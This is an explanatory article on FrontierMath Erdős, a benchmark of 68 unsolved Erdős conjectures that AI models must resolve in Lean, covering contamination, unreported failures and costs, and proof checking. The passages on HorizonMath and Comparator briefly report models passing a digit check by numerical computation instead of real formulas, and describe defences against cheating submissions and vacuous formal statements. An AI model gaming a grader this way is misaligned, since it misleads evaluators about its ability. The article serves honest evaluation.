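# FrontierMath Erdős: measuring AI on unsolved mathematics problems under a fixed budget

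## What the benchmark is and the ideas it rests on

FrontierMath Erdős tests AI models on 68 mathematical conjectures, all of them unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, without human help, and can use at most $300 of paid model use and 72 hours of working time. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, made the benchmark with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. Greg Burnham announced it on 1 September in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

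Resolving a conjecture means proving either it or its negation, and the two count equally. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reported in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures in the first round of testing and four other models resolved none.

### Answer keys and how they wear out

A benchmark gives every model the same questions under the same conditions so that the scores are comparable. Most benchmarks have an answer key, where the makers record the right answer to each question, and a program compares the model's output with it. For example, a question might ask how many ways dominoes can tile a 2 by 10 board. A model that outputs the right answer, 89, gets the point regardless of its reasoning. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath worked this way, with very hard problems whose answers the problem writers already knew. When Epoch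 AI introduced it, models solved less than 2% of the problems.

To write an answer key, somebody has to know the answers beforehand, and known answers tend to end up in print. Contamination is a model's exposure to a test's answers before the test, usually through its training data. A correct answer may then come from memory. Problem 397 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems is a small example. A Google DeepMind system settled it with a simple counterexample, which other people's AI tools later found too. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) checked their system's logs and concluded that it had not copied the solution directly, but they could not exclude that the idea came from the training data.

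The other way a test can fail is saturation, when the leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If one model gets 97 questions out of 100 and another gets 98, the difference may be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. Mathematics tests have been saturating quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page about open problems, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant for only the best human experts.

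Open problems seem to avoid both troubles. If a problem really is open, no training text contains its solution, and a list of sufficiently hard ones leaves plenty of room for improvement over the best current model. But open problems have no answer key, so answers have to be checked some other way.

### Lean and Mathlib

This benchmark uses Lean instead of an answer key to check proofs. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and an expert can take a long time to read a difficult one carefully. In Lean, the author writes the statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Terence Tao (2026) observed in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on the reputation or diligence of its author. Lean can also check a proof when nobody knew the answer beforehand, which is necessary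 for a test made of open problems.

Writing a statement or a proof in Lean is called formalizing it. People rarely do this from scratch, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already defines ordinary mathematical objects (prime numbers, graphs, limits) and contains many theorems about them that a new proof can cite. But Mathlib covers only part of mathematics. If an argument relies on a known theorem that the library lacks, whoever formalizes the argument must also prove that theorem in Lean, which can take more work than formalizing the rest of the argument.

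### Erdős problems, and what "open" means

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mostly in number theory and combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements and structures. He published more than 1,500 papers and was at least as well known for the questions he posed in papers and in letters to colleagues all over the world. For many of them he offered a cash prize from his own money, ranging from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or hard. An Erdős problem is a question that he posed or, in some cases, took from someone else and popularized.

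For a long time nobody had a full list of Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the present list dates from early 2023. Bloom had trouble keeping track of which problems were still open, so he gathered a couple of hundred for his own use and put them on a website, erdosproblems.com. Each problem has its own page, with a status and, since August 2025, a place for comments. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would settle the more obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the list had 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them open. When the benchmark appeared, it had 1,217 problems, 652 of them open.

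Bloom's site had much of what a test for AI needs, although he did not build it for that purpose. It collected a large number of precise questions in one public place. Most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. They also range from easy to extremely hard, so even a weak model might solve some of them, and a strong one would not run out of problems. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that AI laboratories "realized that this could effectively be a benchmark". Hobbyists reached the same conclusion, and by early 2026 new AI solutions were arriving regularly.

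The value of such a solution depends on what "open" means. In the disclaimer on *Erdős Problem #486*, Bloom warns that a problem's status on the site reflects his current belief and that there may be papers he is unaware of. In practice, as Feng and colleagues explain, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A problem can therefore be listed as open even if nobody has tried to solve it. In his notes on AI and the Erdős problems, quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao points out that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that an easy one left untouched for fifty years has not resisted fifty years of effort.

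There is good evidence that many of the open problems were untouched. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran their system on the 700 problems then marked open. They got useful answers to 13, and 8 of these already had a solution in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its writers seem not to have noticed that they had settled a question of Erdős. The other 5 answers appeared to be new, but the team's own experts judged that none would have made a research paper.

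The unit distance problem, number 90 on the site, carried the same label but had become one of the central questions of its field. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Mathematicians published many papers and partial results on it before an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture in May 2026. A plain count of "Erdős problems solved by AI" gives this result the same weight as problem 1089. Bloom had criticised using his site to measure AI progress, partly for this reason.

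### The 68 conjectures

Bloom chose the benchmark problems from the 652 that were open, picking those that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. He required that a solution in either direction, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He had no target number and set no upper limit on difficulty. He ended up with 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, since problem 508 accounts for three and problem 713 for two. Problem 508 asks how many colours are needed to colour the whole plane so that no two points at distance 1 match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value became a conjecture. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom chose the version closest to its spirit. Apart from the three versions of 508, he avoided pairs in which solving one problem would immediately solve the other. The topics reflect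 his own interests as well as those of Erdős, and he calls the selection "very personal and subjective". Seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and he concedes that one new insight might conceivably settle all seven. Still, the bar is much higher than on the site at large. By his rough estimate, AI had solved only 3 to 5 Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

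Two of the 68 give an idea of what the models face.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and it concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, because its 16 subsets produce the sums 0 to 15, each exactly once. The set {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member of such a set can be. For the first n powers of two, starting with 1, the largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} does slightly better than {1, 2, 4, 8}, because it also has 16 different subset sums but its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that such improvements never exceed a constant factor, meaning that there is a fixed number c > 0 such that whenever n numbers between 1 and N have the property, N is at least c · 2ⁿ.

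A weaker lower bound is easy to prove. The 2ⁿ subset sums are distinct integers between 0 and nN, so nN + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ, which makes N at least about 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this in the 1950s to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n, and only the constant had been improved by the time Bloom drew up his list. In 1998, Tom Bohman constructed sets with N no larger than 0.22002 · 2ⁿ, compared with 0.5 · 2ⁿ for the powers of two. Proving the conjecture would require removing the √n from the lower bound, while disproving it would require sets for which N/2ⁿ gets arbitrarily close to zero.

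Problem 74 is about graphs, meaning points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough. A triangle needs three, but deleting any one of its edges makes it bipartite. In 1982 Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked whether an infinite graph can need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it is almost bipartite. Here "almost bipartite" depends on a given function f, which tends to infinity but may do so very slowly. A piece with n vertices counts if removing f(n) edges or fewer is enough to make it bipartite. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, then about ten deletions must be enough for any piece with a thousand vertices, and about twenty for any piece with a million.

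The three suspected that it can for every f, and this is the conjecture in the benchmark. The entry *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number* in Fan Chung's online collection lists a $250 prize for the problem. A proof must cover every function f, including those that grow extremely slowly, while a disproof requires showing only that no graph of the required kind exists for a single f.

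A model works from the Lean version of such a question. For 50 of the 68 conjectures, that version already existed in a library of formalized conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the library. Epoch AI had an AI system formalize the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the results. The library's entry for problem 74, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 74*, expresses the wording above as a chain of short definitions. One gives the smallest number of edges whose deletion makes a given piece of a graph bipartite. Another collects these numbers over all pieces with n vertices, so that the conjecture can compare them with f(n). Mathlib supplies more basic definitions, such as that of a graph.

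## What announcements of solved problems leave unknown

In the lecture behind his 2026 essay, Tao summarized the dispute about AI and mathematics in one sentence: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, be able to do some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" can mean a great deal or very little, so two people who disagree about "AI solving open problems" may be interpreting these terms differently. Announcements by AI companies usually specify only one or two of them.

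Tao complained that most of the public evidence did not come from "controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, what the computing cost, how much people helped, and how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark around these four gaps and a fifth, that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems.

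### Missing failures and missing costs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. They ranged from group theory to lattice cryptography and settled three Erdős problems (146, 180 and 183). OpenAI released the manuscripts with Lean proofs, which is more than most announcements offer. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results" without giving the number of problems they were selected from. In a remark quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that "we did try other major problems without success", but he didn't give a number.

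The missing count of attempts matters because even a low success rate can produce regular announcements of solved problems. In January 2026, a public database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2%. At that rate, AI would solve 7 to 14 problems on a list of about 700 open ones.

Costs are just as easy to misread. OpenAI priced the tokens "needed to find solutions", the small pieces of text by which companies bill the use of a model, at roughly $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement, Willison (2026) took the figure to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, and complained that OpenAI had not said how often it spent that much without finding a solution. But Brown's wording, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026), puts the total at under $2,000 for all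 ten proofs, an average of less than $200 each. Willison's complaint still holds, because the figure doesn't include what OpenAI spent on failed attempts.

Announcements of solved problems leave a lot unknown. Suppose, for example, that three laboratories each announce ten solved problems, every attempt costs $200, and all the problems are equally hard.

| Laboratory | Problems tried | Attempts in total | Chance of success per attempt | Total cost | Cost per solution |
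|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 50% | $4,000 | $400 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| C | 20 | about 1,000 | 1% | about $200,000 | about $20,000 |

Suppose laboratory A tries 20 problems once each and solves ten. B tries 1,000 problems once each and also solves ten. C tries only 20 problems, but keeps trying each one until its model succeeds or has failed 69 times. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability of failing 69 times in a row is 0.99⁶⁹, or about one half, so C also solves about ten. A's model is fifty times as likely as B's or C's to succeed on a given attempt. Yet all three laboratories can truthfully announce ten solutions and say that the successful attempts cost $2,000 in total. C can also report, as A can, that it solved half of the problems it tried.

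The benchmark removes this freedom. Its 68 conjectures were public before anyone could know which ones a later model would solve, and the score counts one attempt at each, all on the same budget. Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and resolved two conjectures, or about $10,000 per resolution with the failures included. That is more than fifty times the August figure, but the two figures measure different things, and nobody can convert one into the other without knowing how much OpenAI's failures cost.

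Some announced solutions come from efforts that cost far more than $200. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI said it had put millions of dollars of computing into its effort on the prize problems.

### Human help and earlier work

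A proof that an AI system finds "autonomously" can still depend heavily on people. Problem 728 is unusually well documented because the discussion took place in public on Bloom's site. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which nobody had found an earlier solution. Kevin Barreto used two systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic. He first obtained a proof of one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. GPT-5.2 Pro then gave a positive answer to a further question, and Aristotle turned that answer into a Lean proof on 6 January 2026.

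The models produced the mathematical argument, but people noticed that the first proof might answer the wrong question, and they decided what to ask next. The public record lets outsiders debate whether this counts as guidance. They cannot do so for most company announcements, because the prompts and exchanges stay private. The benchmark avoids this issue. The Lean statement fixes the version of the problem beforehand, and the model then works alone inside a harness, the fixed software that gives it its tools and limits. Epoch AI has published the harness's code.

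Problem 728 also illustrates the fourth gap, because its solution was new in the sense that nobody had written it down, but its main ideas may not have been. Barreto, who co-wrote the paper by Feng and colleagues, stresses there that the AI arguments for 728 and three other problems closely follow earlier human ones. For 728, the model seems to have drawn on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

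In the best-known case, in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) recounts. The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* listed ten problems under a more accurate description, "locating previously published solutions". This work was useful because it corrected the status of ten entries on the site, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than proving theorems.

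The August 2026 results led to a subtler version of the dispute. OpenAI first wrote that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported objections to two of the ten. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that the manuscript presented this argument as its own. He accused OpenAI of plagiarism. The group theory result combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the manuscript, and blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI later changed its wording.

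These are two different complaints. In October 2025, the complete answers were already in print. In August 2026, some of the ingredients were, and a human mathematician who combined them for the first time would also have had a new theorem. The benchmark uses only open problems, which addresses the first complaint but not the second. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that a solution may turn out to be a small variation on known methods, and that experts may need considerable time to tell.

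### Comparing models on the same problems

A day after the August announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had solved five of the same ten problems. He used a generic prompt, gave the model no internet access, and tried to keep any information about OpenAI's solutions from reaching it. Some people concluded that Astra was no great advance. thezvi criticised OpenAI for not testing its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same problems with a similar budget.

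Alpöge's experiment is informative about Fable, but it cannot rank Fable against Astra. Astra had solved all ten problems on the list, so no other model could score higher. The list excluded any problems that Fable can solve but Astra failed on. It also gave Fable an advantage, because somebody had already picked out ten problems within reach of a current model, and finding such problems among all the open ones is a large part of the difficulty.

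Informal comparisons over time are no more reliable. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had worked for years on quantum parallel repetition, one of the ten problems, said he had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier without much progress. Astra and Fable both solved it. The newer models may be better, but Yuen may also have prompted GPT-5.5 differently or stopped sooner.

Comparing models fairly requires choosing the problems without looking at any model's successes and giving every model the same conditions. *OEIS Open* (2026) did this with 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system built specifically for formal proofs, had earlier resolved 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost. Separate announcements of solved problems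 could not have produced this ranking. The mathematical value of the conjectures is uncertain, however, and the FrontierMath benchmark applies the same method to harder and more important problems.

Tao's example of a controlled test is First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. OpenAI submitted its own attempts in the first round and wrote afterwards that it hoped to discuss "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework" with the organizers. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Seven problems received at least one solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. First Proof provides most of the same missing information, but only for problems that someone has already solved.

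### What the denominators mean

Some developers do report how many problems they tried. This number has been published for three large sweeps, but in each case the percentage of attempted problems solved is easy to misunderstand.

Feng and colleagues ran Gemini on 700 problems and got 13 useful answers, or 1.9%, but this is not the rate at which the system proved open conjectures. The team could not read 700 attempted solutions, so an AI checker first narrowed them to 212 that were potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding fundamental flaws in 137 and judging 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 depended on a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial, which left the 13 useful answers.

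For five of the eight answers that were already in the literature, the system had identified the published solution, and for the other three it found a correct solution that people later discovered in print. Of the five answers that appeared to be new, three settled only one part of a problem with several parts. The other two, to problems 652 and 1051, were complete, but the solution to 652 follows immediately from known results. The success rate is therefore 9% if one counts every technically correct answer, 1.9% for answers to the intended question, 0.7% for new answers and 0.3% for new answers to whole problems. The last figure could be too low, because nobody on the team examined the 488 answers that the checker rejected, and some may have been right. It could also be too high, because someone may yet find an older solution to 1051. The count of new answers had already fallen from nine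 to five as the team searched further. On Tao's advice, the team reported its failures prominently in the paper, and readers could not calculate these rates without those figures.

In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reported that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. According to The Decoder, two of them had been open for 56 years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, so flawed arguments were not the concern they had been with Gemini. But it is unclear how many distinct problems these figures represent. The 353 items were all the Erdős statements that volunteers had by then formalized in Google DeepMind's public library, which often divides a problem into parts or adds weaker and stronger variants.

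Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine successes and found that they belonged to seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously resolved. For example, AlphaProof Nexus settled a variant of Problem 138 that Erdős had also posed, but the version Bloom chose for the benchmark remained open. The library also mixes difficult problems with obscure ones, so the 2.5% success rate describes whatever volunteers had happened to formalize and doesn't predict the rate for the 68 benchmark problems.

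Tsoukalas and colleagues also report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that applies to every problem tried, and a typical problem cost $300, the whole sweep cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each resolved statement.

The third sweep is by far the largest. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, based on OpenAI's repository, that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include the work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI said it had expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated.

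This release answered several of Tao's complaints by giving the number of problems tried, an average cost and a description of the procedure, but outsiders still can't calculate an exact success rate from it. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by the 4,000 problems tried gives 18%, which is certainly wrong because one family of manuscripts can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs of the same thing. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is closer. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts were those that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. If the model also solved less interesting problems, 9.3% is too low. But some families contain only partial progress on a problem, and counting those as solved makes the figure too high.

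The more serious omission is the list of failures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Nobody outside the company can therefore judge how hard the 4,000 problems were, or run another model on the same set. A success rate of about 9% would be much more impressive on a list of famous conjectures than on one padded with neglected questions. The solved problems include many famous ones, so the list was not all padding, but the successes alone cannot show what the rest was like.

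Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to set up, urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. But OpenAI's release omitted the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. One line of the prompt is public, quoted by thezvi (2026), and it told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if the problem was "open".

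Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The article also reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Only three of 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but the withdrawals mean that the numerator can change after publication. That cannot happen in the same way when a score counts only proofs that Lean has accepted.

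### What a small fixed test can miss

The announcements still have value, because a single genuine case is enough to prove that AI can do something at all. One such case is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May. The disproof would be just as valid if the model had failed on a thousand other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom themselves call AI's solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 a watershed.

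The five gaps weaken an announcement in different ways. Unreported failures, unreported costs and missing comparisons with other models do not cast doubt on whether the model solved the problem, but they make it harder to predict what the next attempt will achieve and how much it will cost. Human guidance and earlier literature are more damaging, because either can mean that the model did not solve the problem itself, as in October 2025.

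A controlled test, by contrast, can understate a model's ability. If a model has an independent 1% chance of resolving each of the 68 conjectures, it has about a 50% chance (0.99⁶⁸) of resolving none. On 4,000 problems of the same difficulty, it would solve about 40 on average, and its developer could make an impressive announcement. A company can also look for successes in any field, while the 68 conjectures come mostly from number theory and combinatorics.

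Besides the benchmark run, Epoch AI made additional attempts on the same conjectures with the pre-release Astra, some with larger budgets or other settings. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five conjectures instead of the two counted in the benchmark score. It resolved two of the extra three, problems 548 and 571, in only one of three attempts each, and disproved the third, problem 1, in two of four. Each of these successes cost more than the $300 that the standard rules allow, so the score counts all three conjectures as unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom reported them separately because they consider a resolution mathematically interesting however it was obtained.

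## Grading an answer that nobody knows

A grader with an answer key only has to compare answers, but a grader for an open problem must recognise a correct solution that nobody has seen before, possibly one that uses an unexpected method. Expert referees can do this, and First Proof relied on them, but they have to referee again for each new model. Using a language model as the referee is cheaper but much less reliable. In the sweep by Feng and colleagues, most of the solutions that the AI checker accepted were fundamentally flawed.

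Benchmark makers have let an ordinary program do the grading either by restricting the test to problems whose solutions are easy to check or by requiring a formal proof.

### Answers that a program can check

A problem has a generator–verifier gap if its answer is hard to find but easy for a program to check. One example is finding Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Until August 2026 nobody knew one with 668 rows. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill an array of that size, too many to try, but a laptop can check a candidate in seconds by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Levent Alpöge announced a solution on X, found with two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026) wrote of such announcements in *New Hadamard matrices* that "the tweet basically is the mathematical object", and Alpöge's post contained the array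 itself.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of such problems, in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. HorizonMath had 101 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom compared it with their own benchmark. It now has 113, ten of which have known answers and are used for calibration.

Some HorizonMath problems require an object that may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 by 10 grid of the digits 0 to 9 in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to each other. A model has to submit three grids, and a program checks the rows, columns and pairs. Other problems require an object that beats a published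 record, and the program computes the object's score and compares it with the record.

Most of the problems, however, ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. One of these numbers is an integral with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The program evaluates a proposed formula to high precision and normally accepts it if 20 digits match the reference value. This formula matches to 140 digits.

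Matching digits are strong evidence but not proof. For example, the number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 but not equal to it. Wang and colleagues also give a derivation for the integral, but in general they regard a formula that passes as a strong conjecture until somebody proves it.

Another weakness of the digit test is that a model can pass it by computing the number instead of finding a formula. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain forbidden operations such as numerical integration. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 50 answers that passed the digit test but that this filter rejected. The best score was 13 problems out of 113, including six unsolved ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may sometimes accept a loophole or reject a legitimate answer, so the scores still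 depend partly on an AI judge.

Epoch AI took a more laborious approach in FrontierMath: Open Problems, its other benchmark of unsolved mathematics. Working mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board that includes Bloom screens them for importance, and each problem has its own program for checking answers. The benchmark started with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. One of the original 14 asked for a polynomial of degree 23, with whole-number coefficients, whose roots have the pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M₂₃. Software can quickly compute the symmetries of a given polynomial, but Epoch AI judged that no known technique, including large-scale search, could find a polynomial with the required ones.

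Here too, passing the checker does not always prove that an answer is correct. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. The model submits an algorithm, and because no program can try every number, the checker runs it on a selection of large numbers for which nobody has a construction. In June 2026, a checker accepted answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to a problem about the 2-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂*, the answers were probably correct, but in early July it was still unclear whether the AI systems could prove them. David Roe, who had contributed the problem, and David Turturean later published a write-up of the solution.

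### Why most conjectures do not fit

A checkable answer is usually a single finite object, and most conjectures can't be settled by one. Problem 1 on Bloom's list, the question about sets with distinct subset sums, is typical. No single set can prove that N is always at least c · 2ⁿ, or disprove it, because a disproof requires sets for which N/2ⁿ gets arbitrarily close to zero. A benchmark that requires checkable objects would have to leave this problem out. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this requirement excludes very many important questions, and that AI may be especially good at the kind that remain. Success on those might then be weak evidence of how well AI would do in the rest of mathematics.

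For other conjectures, a submitted object could settle the question in only one direction. Problem 7 asks whether a finite list of arithmetic progressions can cover all the whole numbers if their step sizes are all different, odd and greater than 1. A program could check such a list, but if none exists, a model can't show this by submitting an object, and the task has no solution. Even if a list exists, it may be too large to check. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required form, which would be 5 to 20 of the 50. Nobody knows which ones they are, so a model's failure doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just difficult.

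The checking programs can also be wrong. Epoch AI tests them on easier variants with known solutions, but a correct answer to the open problem may take a form that the programmer didn't anticipate. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where it isn't smooth. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. In September Epoch AI withdrew a third problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the checker.

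### From submission to verdict

Epoch AI considered but rejected Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems. It wanted to include problems that are hard to express in Lean, to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalizing, and to avoid undiscovered bugs in a relatively young system. FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean despite these drawbacks. It can therefore include any conjecture that somebody can state in Lean, even if its solution would not be a checkable object, and it needs no custom checker for each problem.

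Each task has a trusted Lean file that states the conjecture. The model writes its own file, which must contain a complete proof of the conjecture or of its negation. When the model submits, only its Lean source code leaves its working environment. The code goes to a separate, clean installation of Lean, where a program called Comparator judges it. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built Comparator to give a reliable verdict even when the person or model submitting a proof is trying to cheat.

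Lean's Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission separately in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. According to Comparator's documentation, a submission that passes is guaranteed to meet three conditions.

- **It proves the right statement.** The theorem in the submission must be identical to the trusted one, and so must every definition on which it depends. For problem 74, these include the definitions of a graph, of its chromatic number and of the number of edges to delete.
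- **It uses only permitted axioms.** An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. The benchmark allows the three that are standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another concerns grouping objects that count as equivalent, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
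- **Lean's kernel accepts the proof.** The kernel is the core program that applies the rules of logic. People and models usually write proofs with high-level commands that fill in many small steps automatically. Comparator runs the resulting proof through the kernel from the beginning, without relying on any check that the model made while working.

If the submission meets all three conditions, the conjecture counts as resolved, even if the proof is inelegant or nobody understands it.

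### What people still have to trust

Comparator's verdicts depend on software that has to be trusted, which Adamczewski and Bloom list as the kernel, Comparator itself and the sandbox. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, and then only one of the two has to be correct. Epoch AI assumes that Lean contains bugs, but expects false successes to be very rare and fairly easy to recognise.

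A more ordinary source of error is a Lean statement that does not match the original problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Comparator checks only whether the proof is valid. If the trusted file misstates an Erdős problem, a model can produce a valid proof of a different statement.

Such mistakes are common, and 291 have been corrected in Google DeepMind's library, which supplied 50 of the 68 statements. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, however, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those beyond its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because none existed.

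The maintainers later audited 100 of the library's statements, all about results already known to be true, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. *Formal Conjectures* reports that seven of these differed slightly in meaning but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The error rate among the benchmark's 68 statements is unknown. At launch, Epoch AI said errors might remain in the 18 statements it had formalized with AI and it was seeking further expert review.

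Someone will probably notice an error that makes a statement too easy, because a model will resolve the statement and people will look at how it did so. The maintainers of the DeepMind library use AI proofs and disproofs to find mistakes this way. An error that makes a statement harder than the original problem is more difficult to notice, because the only sign is that models keep failing to resolve it.

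### False and undecidable conjectures

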